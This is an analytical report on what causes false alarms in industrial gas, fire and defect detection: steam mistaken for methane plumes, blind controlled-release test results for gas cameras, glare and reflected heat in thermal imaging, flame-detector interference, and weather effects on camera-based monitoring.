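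Wang and a colleague filmed methane releases at a test centre in Colorado over five days in July 2017. They made 31 usable 24-minute videos, each divided into eight three-minute segments with different flow rates. The first segment of each video supplied the "non-leak" frames, at most 93 minutes in total, all showing the same equipment as the leak footage.

Wang lists the flow in the non-leak segments as 0.3 standard cubic feet per hour, although the text describes it as zero. The figure may only be the meter's reading with the valve closed. If the flow was real, some of the "gas-free" frames contained a trace of methane. Wang states that the videos include no steam, vapour or moving vegetation, and that the team kept out cars and people because this was a first study.

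GasNet therefore learned to distinguish a plume from the same scene without a plume. It did this well at close range, and a single model trained on all distances and leak sizes reached 95% accuracy. Wang's tests used equal numbers of leak and non-leak frames, so the false-positive rate at that accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The tests used a different separator (a vessel that splits gas from liquids) from the training videos, but the site and season were the same.

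Wang expected GasNet to perform well on real leaks too, because background subtraction isolates the leak whatever the background looks like. This holds for pipes and walls that stay still. At a plant with a steam vent, background subtraction would remove the pipes but leave the moving steam, which the network was never trained to classify.

Wang also tested a simpler method that measured movement between frames and reported a leak whenever enough pixels moved fast enough, so any sufficiently large cloud of steam would trigger it. This method was less accurate than GasNet.

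### Looking for gas with the words "white steam"

Some recent systems rely on the resemblance between steam and gas. Guo, Du and Du (2025), in *LangGas*, describe one that finds leaks without any training on gas images. It works in five stages:

1. Background subtraction keeps whatever has moved in the last 30 frames and brightens it by up to 15 times.
2. OWLv2, a network that finds objects from a written description, looks for "white steam" in the result.
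3. A second description, which covers people, cars, birds and bikes, lets OWLv2 reject moving objects that match it better.
4. A time filter drops any detection without a similar one in the previous ten frames, and fills short gaps.
5. Another general-purpose network traces the outline of what remains.

Guo and colleagues chose the description "white steam" because OWLv2 learned mainly from ordinary colour photographs, in which most gas is invisible. In infrared, a gas plume looks the way steam or smoke does in a photograph. They compared seven descriptions on SimGas, their set of computer-generated leaks. Precision here is the share of marked pixels that belong to gas.

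| Description | IoU | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| white steam | 69% | 83% |
| white smoke | 68% | 81% |
| white methane leak on black background in the infrared image | 67% | 79% |
| methane gas leak | 62% | 75% |
| gas leak | 60% | 77% |
| white gas | 57% | 80% |
| white plume | 34% | 52% |

The system found gas more accurately when given the words "white steam" than "gas leak". The comparison slightly favours words for steam and smoke, because Guo and colleagues created the leaks with smoke-simulation software. They also tested the system on GasVid, judging the results by eye because the videos have no outlines of the gas to compare with. It generally raised no false positives in frames without a leak, but GasVid has no steam that it could mistake for gas.

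The language stage does remove false positives caused by objects that don't look like steam. In the SimGas videos with people, cars and other moving objects, background subtraction alone had a precision of 53%, and the full system reached 79%. Precision was also 79% without the time filter, which mainly raised recall in those videos, from 65% to 84%.

Real steam would exactly match the description that the second stage uses to find gas. Adding "steam" to the list of things to reject would not solve the problem, because the system would then reject the appearance it uses to recognise gas. The time filter would not help either, since steam from a vent usually lasts more than one frame.

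Most of the system's alarms near a busy steam vent would then be false, as in the earlier example of a model that treats anything drifting across the picture as gas.

### Steam as a hint in a trained model

*JVLGS* (Zhao, Pang and Du, 2025) uses similar words differently. Its model learns from labelled gas videos and uses four phrases ("white steam", "floating steam", "billowing smoke" and "blowing smoke") only to adjust its visual features. Such a model could in principle learn to reject steam if its training videos contained steam labelled as harmless.

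Zhao and colleagues measure the benefit of the phrases in two ways, with different results. They score the model on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines overlap with the accuracy of the outline. In one comparison on SimGas, "white steam" added 15 points on average and all four phrases together added 26. In another, removing the whole language module lowered the score only from 66.0 to 63.2. They may have removed the phrases from a model trained with them in the first comparison, and trained a new model without them in the second. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate of how much language helps.

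On IGS-Few, a set of 27 infrared videos, the language module made almost no difference (72.03 without it and 72.05 with it). The training and test frames come from the same videos, so the model was tested on scenes it had been trained on. LangGas scored only 12.9 on these videos, against 58.8 on SimGas. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unsteady backgrounds, which cause background subtraction to fail. Unlike most of its competitors, LangGas was also not trained on these scenes.

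*JVLGS* also gives some of the most specific evidence about false positives in gas-free frames. Earlier models often marked clouds as leaks, and in one video they marked an area where only the brightness fluctuated. Zhao and colleagues remove such errors with morphological opening. This operation shrinks every marked region by a set amount and then expands what is left, so small specks that vanish in the first step do not return.

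Morphological opening raised the score on SimGas from 41.8 to 66.0, a much larger gain than the language module's. The scoring may explain part of this. Under the usual form of the overlap measure, a gas-free frame scores 100 if the model marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one pixel, so removing a few specks can raise the average considerably. On IGS-Few, opening added only 0.02 points.

Morphological opening removes small regions, whatever they show. It would leave a large steam cloud in the image but might remove a faint or distant leak. Zhao and colleagues found that too large a setting removed parts of real leaks, which could not be restored afterwards.

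### Real leaks, but no score for steam

The Industry Invisible Gas dataset (IIG) better reflects conditions at working sites. Its 5,569 images show real leaks at pump seals, tank vents, petrol stations, chimneys and other industrial equipment. In *Edge-Aware and Content-Adaptive Infrared Gas Leak Detection for Industrial Safety Monitoring*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on these images to draw a box around each plume. Its average precision was 84.3%, with a box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the labelled one. Average precision combines precision at many levels of recall, so, like the AUROC, it does not give the false-alarm rate at any one threshold.

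Li and colleagues trace the remaining false positives to pipes, valves and hot backgrounds that produce plume-like patterns. They also saw signs that greater sensitivity brings more false positives when they tested part of the detector that emphasises edges. Making it respond to diagonal edges as well as horizontal and vertical ones raised average precision, under a stricter scoring rule, from 22.1% to 24.0% on small plumes but lowered it from 28.8% to 27.9% across plumes of all sizes. They suggest that the extra directions also picked up more background edges.

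None of the results above treats steam as a separate class, so a developer's claim to have solved the problem is hard to check. *Intellired System for Autonomous Detection of Hydrocarbon Releases* describes a commercial gas camera with built-in filters that "eliminate interferences like steam, and moving objects". The field tests in its summary concern how far away the camera can detect a propane leak. They are evidence of recall, but a camera that flagged every steam cloud could also pass them.

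There is also no readily available public count of steam alarms at working plants, although operators and camera suppliers may keep records. A useful count would give the number of steam releases in view, the share that set off an alarm and the weather at the time. By the same arithmetic as in Deng's calibration, 299 independent releases without an alarm would support a claim that the system flags at most 1% of steam releases. A vent that releases steam ten times a day reaches 299 in a month, but releases from one vent in similar weather are hardly independent.

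### Steam and smoke

Oil and gas companies burn unwanted gas at flares, and some flares use steam to suppress smoke, so a white cloud there can be normal. However, the University of Waterloo's *Optical gas imaging*, a description of laboratory research, says that steam and cross-winds can significantly reduce the share of gas that a flare burns. If that share falls from 98% to 90%, five times as much unburned gas escapes.

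The same cloud may then contain steam, soot, carbon dioxide and methane. An operator who sees white vapour and dismisses the gas alarm could be wrong. Conversely, a smoke detector aimed at the flare may report steam as smoke, which would suggest that the flare needs more steam when it already has plenty.

Fire detectors that use ordinary cameras have a similar problem, because smoke and steam both scatter visible light and blur what lies behind them. According to Wang, one common way to find smoke is to look for pixels with low colour saturation, meaning close to grey. White steam also has low saturation. Other methods use soft texture or movement, and steam has both.

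The dry-ice test in *MmodalFire* gives some idea of the effect. It pushed the video model's score just over the fire threshold. Dry-ice fog consists mainly of condensed water droplets, so it is a reasonable, though colder, stand-in for steam. But a person was also moving in the room, and the test does not show how much the fog and the movement each contributed to the score.

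## What do blind tests of gas cameras show about false alarms?

In a blind controlled-release test, a test centre lets out gas without telling the camera's developer when, where or how much. The procedure has three steps:

1. Staff release methane from a hidden outlet at a metered rate, then stop and let the air clear.
2. The system under test watches the site and reports every leak it detects.
3. Staff match the reports with the releases to count false positives and misses.

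Periods without gas matter most for measuring false alarms. During a release, staff may count an alarm as correct even if something else set it off. Calculating a false-alarm rate therefore requires the number of gas-free hours.

### SENSIA's camera at METEC

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets oil and gas companies replace some manual leak inspections with approved alternatives. EPA's *Alternative Test Method (MATM-018)*, from 2026, covers RedLook, an automated system from SENSIA. An infrared camera films the equipment from at least 10 metres above the ground, and a neural network looks for plumes by their contrast and how they change over time.

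The main evidence comes from a 12-day test in June 2024 at the Methane Emissions Technology Evaluation Center (METEC), an outdoor site at Colorado State University with decommissioned oil and gas equipment. Neither SENSIA nor GTC Analytics, the firm that ran the test, had the release data until the test ended. The camera switched between a group of wellheads and a group of tanks every two minutes. Releases lasted 14 to 18 minutes, at rates from less than a gram to 6.7 kilograms an hour.

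| | Correct | Wrong | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 189 detected | 13 missed | 36 | 238 |
| Alarms | 189 true | 1 false | 7 | 197 |

The system detected 189 of the 202 counted releases (94% recall), and one of its 190 counted alarms (0.5%) was false. The counts exclude seven other alarms, and EPA gives no reason for the exclusions. If all seven were false, 8 of 197 alarms (4%) would be false.

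The 0.5% is the share of alarms that were false, so it depends on how often the test centre released gas, which was about 20 times a day. A working site has far fewer leaks. Suppose a site has one leak a month, and the camera catches 94% of leaks and still raises one false alarm every 12 days. It would then average 2.5 false alarms and 0.94 correct ones a month, so 73% of its alarms would be false.

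The figure of one false positive every 12 days is a guess, because EPA does not state how many gas-free hours the camera monitored. The single false positive would amount to one every two days if the camera monitored 50 such hours, or one every eight days if it monitored 200. A single event is also weak evidence of a rate, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be nearly five times as high.

Some correct alarms might look false to the person who investigates them. Of the 189 true alarms, 163 identified the right piece of equipment and 26 identified only the right group of equipment. Under the method, the site operator inspects components within 1 metre of the detection, and could find nothing if the leak is on a neighbouring tank.

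### An operating envelope that leaves out steam

EPA also sets an operating envelope, the conditions under which the camera's footage counts as valid. The table compares the envelope's weather limits with conditions during the METEC test.

| | Permitted | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −20 to 50 °C | 11.7 to 34.4 °C |
| Wind | 0.8 to 11 m/s | 0.81 to 11.12 m/s (mean 3.96) |
| Relative humidity | Up to 95% | Not stated |
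| Precipitation | None | Not stated |

The camera must also have a clear line of sight, stay within 50 metres of the equipment and never point into the sun. The image must be free of persistent glare before each screening.

The method's table of interferences does not list steam. When a vent releases steam on a dry day with 60% humidity, conditions still meet every weather limit because the weather station measures the surrounding air, not the plume. The line-of-sight rule might cover a thick cloud of steam, but its examples of obstructions are new equipment, structures and vehicles. Someone would have to notice the steam on the live feed and decide to treat it as an obstruction.

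The developer claims that training on hundreds of thousands of labelled images "drastically reduces the occurrence of false positives" because the model analyses the plume and not the background, but gives no before-and-after figures. As with GasNet, ignoring the background would not prevent false alarms from steam.

The weather limits also only partly prevent false alarms. A screening window lasts until the camera has collected 15 minutes of valid footage for each view, up to a maximum of five days. Minutes with rain do not count towards the 15, but the system can raise an alarm at any point in the window, including during rain. The limits therefore mainly ensure that a finding of "no leak" rests on usable footage. If the weather never allows 15 valid minutes, the operator has to do a survey with a handheld gas camera instead.

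Every detection, whatever its size, triggers an alarm that requires follow-up with a handheld gas camera or a portable gas analyser. The method requires screening two or four times a year, depending on the site, and the screening windows total at most 20 days a year. If a company ran the system all year, steam could set it off on many more days.

### Eight systems at TADI

*Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at TADI, TotalEnergies' test site in south-western France. The trial ran for four weeks in June and September 2024 and included SENSIA's camera and seven other commercial systems. It was divided into 45-minute slots with 15-minute breaks between them, and gas flowed in all but a few slots, called "zero releases".

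In the published results, false positives made up 0 to 11% of all the estimates a system submitted. The number of zero releases in the last column of this table is derived from the same percentages.

| System | Type | Estimates | False positives | Zero releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeromon | Drone | 9 | 1 (11%) | 1 |
| SeekOps | Drone | 29 | 1 (3%) | 1 |
| GSMA AUSEA | Drone | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Flylogix | Drone | 18 | 0 | 1 |
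| GHGSat | Satellite | 1 | – | 0 |
| Sensirion | Point sensors | 131 | 1 (1%) | 7 |
| SLB | Laser camera | 75 | 1 (1%) | 3 |
| SENSIA | Infrared camera | 71 | 0 | 3 |

No system had more than one false positive. Aeromon's rate of 11% looks the worst only because it submitted so few estimates (nine). Aeromon and SeekOps each reported gas in the only zero release they measured, while Sensirion did so in one of seven. Across all systems, four of the 17 results for zero releases (24%) were false positives.

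SENSIA's camera raised no false alarms in the three tests in which no gas was released, which lasted two and a quarter hours in total. Three tests are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

The format also made the task easier than continuous monitoring. The organisers announced the start and end of each slot by radio, and McManemin and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made detection look better than it was. A system had to be right only once per slot, and a brief false alarm during a break or overnight would not have counted. The teams also had four weeks to submit their results, whereas a control-room operator has to respond to an alarm as it comes.

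The site may also have made some systems look worse. Several participants reported background methane, possibly from nearby industrial operations, so a "false" detection in a zero release could have been real gas from somewhere else.

### Eleven weeks of monitoring

METEC has also run longer tests. *Controlled Testing of Next Generation Leak Detection and Quantification Solutions* (Ilonze, 2025) covers 29 systems that METEC tested between 2021 and 2023. Sixteen were continuous monitors, which ran day and night for at least 11 weeks. Their developers did not know when or where releases would happen, or how many there would be.

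Seven of the monitors were cameras or scanning lasers. Ilonze groups the two types together and identifies each system only by a letter, so the results for cameras alone are unknown. The counts of false positives below are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Reports | False positives | False positives with no gas flowing | Releases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 69 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
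| I | 34 | 6 (18%) | 5 | 92% |
| B | 250 | 78 (31%) | 48 | 61% |
| O | 324 | 112 (35%) | 37 | 41% |
| L | 254 | 89 (35%) | 85 | 36% |
| H | 56 | 22 (39%) | 21 | 91% |
| G | 20 | 12 (60%) | 11 | 96% |

The remaining false positives were extra reports while gas was flowing, such as a system reporting two leaks when there was only one. Such reports make up most of system O's 35%, but nearly all of system L's false positives occurred when no gas was flowing. These averaged about one a day if system L's test lasted exactly 11 weeks.

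The only system in the table without false positives also missed 218 of 287 releases. An operator who wanted few interruptions might still choose it, but could not assume that no alarm meant no release. Systems G and H missed more than 90% of releases and still had high shares of false positives, so low sensitivity does not guarantee few false alarms.

When matching alarms to releases, staff allowed 20 minutes on either side of each release, so a false alarm shortly after the gas stopped could count as a correct detection of a release the system had missed.

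Nine monitors were networks of point sensors, which measure gas in the air that reaches them. One sent only two reports, both correct. For the other eight, between 10% (39 of 376) and 83% (about 2,375 of 2,875) of reports were false positives. At the network with the highest share, three quarters of the false positives were surplus reports.

All but one of the cameras and lasers had a much higher share of false positives than SENSIA's 0.5% in 2024. SENSIA's later test was shorter, and its camera monitored only two groups of equipment, so the figures do not show how much the technology has improved. SENSIA also took part in the earlier programme, but those results do not name the participants, so its two results cannot be compared.

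A claim by Kuva Systems (2022), another gas camera manufacturer, has the same problem. The company announced that its system had gone through five months at METEC "without a single false positive detection". The press release does not give the number of alarms or missed releases, and a camera that seldom raised an alarm could achieve the same record.

### Gas-free time in Texas

Unlike the METEC and TADI results, those from a trial in south Texas include a count of gas-free time. *Single-Blind Controlled Release Testing* (Fasasi, 2025) describes the 57-day trial of a network of six laser-based point sensors. The system had to report every 15 minutes whether it detected a leak of more than 2.5 kilograms an hour. Its developer knew where the gas outlet was but not when gas would flow or how much.

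The false-positive rate was 0.2%, or 9 of the 4,745 intervals in which the release was at or below 2.5 kilograms an hour. All nine occurred among the 192 intervals with a small release, so gas was present each time and the system only overestimated the amount. It reported nothing in the other 4,553 intervals, which totaled 1,138 hours without a release.

If the intervals were independent, that record would support a claim of at most one false alarm every 16 days, at 95% confidence. But neighbouring intervals share the same weather, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The system also missed 59 of the 408 larger releases.

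The result says little about cameras, which do not measure methane directly, but the same method of counting would work for them.

### Human camera operators

Many companies already look for leaks with handheld gas cameras, so the people who use them provide a baseline. METEC's *OGI Efficacy* summarises a study with staff from 13 oil and gas operators, three survey contractors and eight regulatory groups. Over 30 days, the participants searched for hidden leaks at more than 1,400 test points and carried out 70 control tests without emissions.

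In *Detection Limits of Optical Gas Imaging for Natural Gas Leak Detection*, Zimmerle gives false-positive figures by the camera operators' level of experience.

| Surveyors | False reports on pads without leaks | False reports on pads with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 1 of 30 tests | 9 of 490 tests |
| Inexperienced | 1 of 23 tests | 1 of 453 tests |
| Novices | 1 of 5 tests | 9 of 89 tests |

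Zimmerle concludes that false positives are not an issue for surveyors with even modest experience. The sample from leak-free pads is too small to confirm this, since 1 of 30 is compatible with a rate of up to 15%. The larger sample from leaking pads supports the conclusion better. Experienced surveyors made more false reports there than inexperienced ones, but they also found far more leaks. The most experienced group found 75% of the leaks, about 1.6 times the share the others found.

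Surveyors can also change their viewpoint, unlike a fixed camera. METEC notes that experienced surveyors seem to look at a component from several angles when the ground is behind it. A surveyor who sees a white cloud can walk around it and find the vent it comes from.

The number of false alarms also depends on how much time is spent watching. A surveyor who visits four times a year and makes a false report on one in 30 leak-free visits would make one every seven or eight years. An automated camera with one false alarm every 12 days would raise about 30 a year. Continuous monitoring can find a leak months before the next survey, but it also picks up more of the passing disturbances that can set off a false alarm.

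### From well pads to refineries

These tests are good evidence that some cameras can find methane at known distances and wind speeds. The June 2024 test also suggests that SENSIA's software rarely mistakes wellheads and tanks for gas in warm weather. But a refinery differs from the test sites in ways that are likely to affect false alarms.

METEC imitates onshore production sites, but its equipment was not heated in the study of human operators, whereas some sites heat theirs in normal operation. Zimmerle points out that more complex facilities have tightly packed equipment and more vibration, which may make leaks harder to detect. EPA lists well sites, production facilities and compressor stations for SENSIA's method, so its approval is not evidence of how well the method works at refineries.

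The tests also cover cold weather poorly. SENSIA's camera may operate at −20 °C, but the air at METEC never fell below 11.7 °C during its test. Both parts of the TADI trial took place between June and September, and the Texas trial ran from March to May. The 11-week METEC tests paused when it was too cold for the gas flow meters, which work down to 0 °C. Refineries would most need results from winter, because steam clouds last longer in the cold.

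Like the studies of gas-detection software, these tests give no separate false-alarm rate for steam. A test centre could measure one by releasing steam without methane at random times, as TADI did with slots without gas. A camera would also have to run for about 90 gas-free days without a false alarm to support a claim of at most one a month.

Such a record would be hard to collect at a refinery, because the plant may have real leaks that nobody knows about. Staff would have to check each alarm with a second instrument before they could call it false.

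## Why do glare, reflections and weather set off alarms?

Glare can trigger an alarm when nothing has entered the scene, because a surface in view is reflecting light from a lamp or the sun. Weather can affect the lens, the camera's mount, or the air between the camera and the scene.

### Highlights, saturation and exposure

A matt surface such as concrete reflects light in all directions, so it looks about equally bright from anywhere. Polished metal and still water act like mirrors and reflect light at the same angle at which it arrives. Their reflections reach a camera only if it is in certain positions, but they can be extremely bright. When the sun is overhead, still water reflects only about 2% of the light, yet the sun's image in it is about 900 times as bright as a perfectly white matt surface in the same sunlight. When the sun is 10° above the horizon, water reflects about a third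 of the light.

Glare can be too bright for a pixel to record. In an ordinary 8-bit image, the pixel's value stops at 255, or saturates, whether the light is ten or a thousand times too strong. All three colour channels reach this limit, so the highlight turns white and hides the texture of the surface beneath it. The centre of a flame often saturates as well, so it can look the same as a highlight.

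When glare brightens part of an image, automatic exposure darkens the rest. Suppose a camera keeps the average pixel value at 100, and sunlight then strikes a wet patch that fills 10% of the image and saturates at 255. To restore the average, the camera darkens the other 90% to about 83. Software that flags any pixel that changes by more than 10 levels may then flag most of the image, although only the lighting on the patch has changed. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing vision software, lists skewed exposure as an effect of glare.

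*Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11 on Raspberry Pi* (2026) reports that in field trials with cement clinker, rapid changes between harsh sunlight and shaded indoor chutes over-exposed parts of the image. The camera's dynamic range of 120 decibels, a ratio of a million to one between the strongest and weakest light it can record, reduced the problem significantly, but the developers still recommend extra lighting.

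A highlight on metal can have a sharp edge, which a defect detector may report as a scratch. Moving the camera would reveal the error, because the highlight would move across the surface and a real scratch would not. For example, if a camera and a lamp hang at the same height above a polished floor, shifting the camera 10 cm sideways moves the highlight 5 cm across the floor. This check isn't possible with a fixed camera. The sun's reflection still drifts through a fixed camera's view over the day, and ripples on water break it into flickering points.

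### Reflected heat

Thermal cameras have the same problem with reflected heat. A surface's emissivity is the share of thermal radiation it emits compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. An opaque surface reflects the remainder, so a surface with an emissivity of 0.1 reflects 90% of the heat radiation that reaches it. For a camera set to an emissivity of 1, and ignoring the air in between,

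reading ≈ *ε* × *T*<sub>surface</sub> + (1 − *ε*) × *T*<sub>reflected</sub>

where *ε* is the emissivity. Polished steel at 20 °C that faces a surface at 100 °C therefore reads 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 92 °C, enough to set off an alarm at 80 °C. The formula is a linear approximation. The last column of the table uses the full law for total radiation, which rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature.

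| Surface | Emissivity | True temperature | Reflected surroundings | Reading (linear) | Reading (full law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished steel | 0.1 | 20 °C | 100 °C | 92 °C | 94 °C |
| Painted steel | 0.9 | 20 °C | 100 °C | 28 °C | 31 °C |
| Polished steel | 0.1 | 150 °C | 20 °C | 33 °C | 42 °C |

The last row is a miss. The steel is 70 °C above the alarm level, but the camera mostly records its cool surroundings.

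Entering the correct emissivity helps only if the operator also knows the temperature of whatever the steel reflects. In the first row, an operator who enters a reflected temperature of 95 °C instead of 100 °C gets a corrected reading of 65 °C for steel that is at 20 °C. Each degree of error in the reflected temperature causes a nine-degree error in the corrected reading.

These reflections are also hard to recognise by eye. A surface acts as a mirror if its roughness is small compared with the wavelength, and many thermal cameras work at around 10 micrometres, about 20 times the wavelength of visible light. Brushed metal that looks dull can therefore reflect a clear thermal image of a passing forklift, which the camera records as a warm spot moving across a cold tank.

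According to FLIR, sun reflections are much stronger in the mid-wave infrared band, where methane cameras work, than in the long-wave band. The difference can be estimated from the laws of thermal radiation, assuming the air absorbs nothing. At 4 micrometres, in the mid-wave band, sunlight scattered by a perfectly white surface would be about four times as strong as the radiation from a perfect emitter at 27 °C. At 10 micrometres, in the long-wave band, it would be less than 1% as strong as the emitter's radiation.

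### How optical flame detectors work

Many industrial sites use optical flame detectors, which measure radiation in a few narrow bands and form no picture. INERIS's *Comparative performance tests on flame detectors* (2011), from the French institute for industrial risks, describes the main types:

- **Single-band infrared** detectors respond at about 4.4 micrometres, where hot carbon dioxide from burning hydrocarbons radiates strongly. They also require the signal to flicker slowly, as a flame does.
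- **Multi-band infrared** detectors compare this band with others on either side and check for flicker.
- **Ultraviolet** detectors respond between 185 and 265 nanometres, a range chosen to exclude most sunlight.
- **Combined ultraviolet and infrared** detectors use both signals to confirm a fire.

Suppose a flame gives signals of 2, 10 and 3 in three neighbouring infrared bands, and sunlit metal gives 12, 10 and 8. A single-band detector that measures only the middle band receives 10 from both. Sunlight reflected off rippling water also flickers like a flame. A multi-band detector can still reject the sunlight, because only the flame's signal peaks in the middle band.

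INERIS exposed detectors to possible false-alarm sources, in most cases starting from 15 cm away. The method section mentions nine detectors, but the results cover 11 or 12 for each source:

| Source | Detectors that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Arc welding | 11 of 11 |
| Flashing halogen lamp | 5 of 11 |
| Incandescent bulbs | 2 of 11 |
| Sparks from grinding | 2 of 11 |
| Electrostatic sparks | 1 of 12 |
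| Flashing xenon lamp | 0 of 11 |
| Camera flash | 0 of 11 |

Welding set off every detector, even the multi-band models, which INERIS's own overview lists as insensitive to welding. The short distance probably explains much of this. Manufacturers advise keeping detectors away from welding and do not guarantee immunity to it.

The halogen lamp flashed 2.7 times a second. INERIS interrupted its test flames at a similar rate, twice a second, after finding that detectors responded best at that setting. A hot filament also emits plenty of infrared, so the lamp resembled a flame in both infrared strength and flicker rate.

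INERIS concludes that the detectors that responded fastest to fire were the most prone to false alarms, but the link is loose. One combined detector recognised a methane flame in about five seconds and raised a false alarm only during welding, though it was not tested with sparks. INERIS did not include sunlight in the tests, so the results cannot confirm the claim that sunlight does not affect infrared detectors.

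*Optical Fire Detection (OFD) for Military Aircraft Hangars* (Gottuk, Scheffey and colleagues, 2000) compared six flame detector models for the US Navy. In the false-alarm tests, a rotating wheel interrupted the light of a 1,000-watt lamp up to 25 times a second. Two models that used three infrared bands responded under very few conditions, while two that combined ultraviolet and infrared sensing responded under the most. A filter that blocked the lamp's ultraviolet light stopped every response from the combined models. The models that resisted false alarms best also did well at detecting fires. Waving a small torch in front of one three-band model could still set it off, but only with difficulty.

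Hot exhaust is harder to reject because it contains the same hot carbon dioxide as a flame. Occupational Health & Safety's *A Visual Aide* (2007) lists carbon dioxide from pipeline pumping stations as a source of false readings, along with sunlight and reflections of gas flares. Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Fire & Gas Detection Technologies Inc* warns that aircraft exhaust may cause many false alarms in standard three-band detectors. Both articles promote a supplier's alternative and give no false-alarm counts, but the physical explanation is sound.

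### Imitation flames on video

Video flame detectors look for the colour, shape, edges and movement of fire. Some developers program these features by hand, and others let a neural network learn them. According to *Attention-Based Spatio-Temporal Approach for Fire and Smoke Detection* (2026), requiring movement prevents the software from classifying the sun as fire. A rippling reflection, like the one on the pump hall floor, may still trigger an alarm because it moves.

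Lamps that look steady to a person can appear to a camera to flicker at a rate similar to a flame's. On a 50-hertz electricity supply, many lamps brighten and dim 100 times a second. A camera that takes 30 frames a second samples this too slowly and can record a 10-hertz pulse instead.

Gottuk, Harrison and colleagues (2004), in *An Initial Evaluation of Video-based Fire Detection Technologies*, tested two commercial systems in a room built to resemble a ship's compartment. Both systems used the same three cameras and relied mainly on recognising smoke. One raised alarms in 4 of 14 tests without a fire and the other in 8, while conventional smoke detectors did so in 3 to 5. Welding, burnt toast and spray deodorant set off both video systems. Only the system that raised more alarms reacted to changes in light. It raised an alarm 14 seconds into a test where staff opened a delivery door to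 let in sunlight, and 46 seconds into one where they switched the lamps on and off.

The manufacturer later said that adjusting the settings would deal with such alarms, but scheduling constraints had kept it from doing so once the main tests began. A separate flame-recognition program raised only 2 alarms in the 14 tests, but detected only 6 of 16 flaming fires, most of which were small. These systems are more than 20 years old, so the counts are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting how current products behave.

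Without further checks, the neural network in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) also raised an alarm on 52% of harmless video clips. The rate was 69% for harmless clips chosen to resemble fire and 22% for those chosen to resemble smoke. Requiring detections to persist over time lowered the overall false alarm rate to 4%, and the system still detected 23 of 24 real events.

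Single images don't allow such a check. On D-Fire, a public set of fire and smoke images, the same developers filtered detections by colour, size and confidence. The filters reduced false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9% of the 2,005 harmless test images, but they also reduced detection of real events from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour filter caused more than half of the lost detections, so colour alone is a poor way to tell fire from things that look like it.

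### Fog, rain, wind and low sun

Developers have had few outdoor images of industrial equipment to work with. In 2022, Bao and colleagues listed 11 anomaly detection datasets, nine of them from indoor manufacturing. The other two, including their own, contain synthetic images, and theirs does not vary the weather.

**Fog** replaces part of the light from an object with grey light scattered by the droplets. Suppose 30% of an object's light gets through and the fog has a brightness of 200. A dark pipe with a value of 20 then appears at 146, and a wall with a value of 120 appears at 176. The difference between them shrinks from 100 levels to 30. The fogged area looks pale and grey with soft edges, as smoke does.

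*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) reports that two small neural networks flagged 2.4% and 2.9% of the harmless D-Fire images, or roughly 48 and 58 images, at a threshold of 0.25. The highest-scoring false alarms included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a bedroom wall lamp. Some alarms came from small spots near the horizon on hillside cameras, which may have been real smoke that nobody had labelled. D-Fire does not consist of industrial footage, and Sandireddy does not count how many of the alarms involved fog.

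At night, fog adds bright shapes to camera images. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of railway monitoring, explains that droplets scatter light forwards into halos around lamps and headlights. They also scatter light back into the camera, which makes the whole image hazy. Moisture can then condense on the lens and blur the image further.

**Drops and dirt on the lens** create blobs that stay in the same place in the image while the scene changes. They can look large because they are close to the camera. For a camera with a 60° field of view, a 3 mm drop on a window 20 mm from the lens covers about 13% of the image width, as much as a 3 m object 20 m away. The drop is also out of focus, which makes it fainter but spreads it over more of the image. An anomaly detector trained on images taken through a clean window may flag every image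 until someone wipes the drop away.

Software can look for a dirty or covered lens, but this adds another detector with its own errors. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested such a monitor on synthetic sequences. In one test, the monitor raised no false alarms on 12 clean sequences but found only 6 of 18 faults. Without a special check, it also raised a false alarm in half of the sequences where the camera changed mode.

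**Rain, snow and insects** add movement to the scene. A 5 mm fly 20 cm from the lens can cover as much of the image as a half-metre object 20 m away. A raindrop falling at 8 m a second leaves a 16 cm streak during a 1/50-second exposure. Each streak disappears within a few frames, but in steady rain or snow others replace it, so a rule that only requires continued movement may not filter them out.

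**Wind** shakes the camera mount and shifts the whole picture. If a camera spreads a 60° view over 1,920 pixels, a sway of 0.1° moves the image by about three pixels. Software that compares neighbouring frames then detects changes along every strong edge, such as pipes, railings and ladders. Aligning the frames first should reduce this, but measuring the shift is unreliable. In the tests of the lens monitor, a standard alignment method detected the shift in all six clips that had one, but also reported a shift in three of six clips that had none.

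**Low sun** lengthens shadows and makes them move faster. At a latitude of 45°, the shadow of a 5 m post grows from 28 m to 32 m in the six minutes or so that the sun takes to sink from 10° to 9° above the horizon. A background model that updates every few seconds can adapt to this, but a detector trained on noon images may flag the same long shadows every evening. Passing clouds change the light much faster, more like the delivery door opening in the video test.

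The figures for drops, insects, rain, wind and shadows follow from geometry. They give the size of each disturbance but not how often it sets off an alarm, which depends on the site and the software.

### When bad conditions hide the event

Several of these conditions cause more misses than false alarms. In the conveyor belt trials, cement dust settled on the belt and the lens, and thick layers made small punctures hard to tell from the surrounding rubber. The developers report occasional misses as a result. Vibration blurs fine detail, and a deep shadow or a saturated highlight can hide a defect completely. INERIS notes that gases, vapours or smoke can also block the signal to an ultraviolet flame detector, which may therefore fail in a smoky fire.

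Fog can look like smoke and can also hide it. In Sandireddy's study, the images the network missed included a faint plume in haze and a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset. The network drew no box in these images, so no alarm threshold could have caught them.

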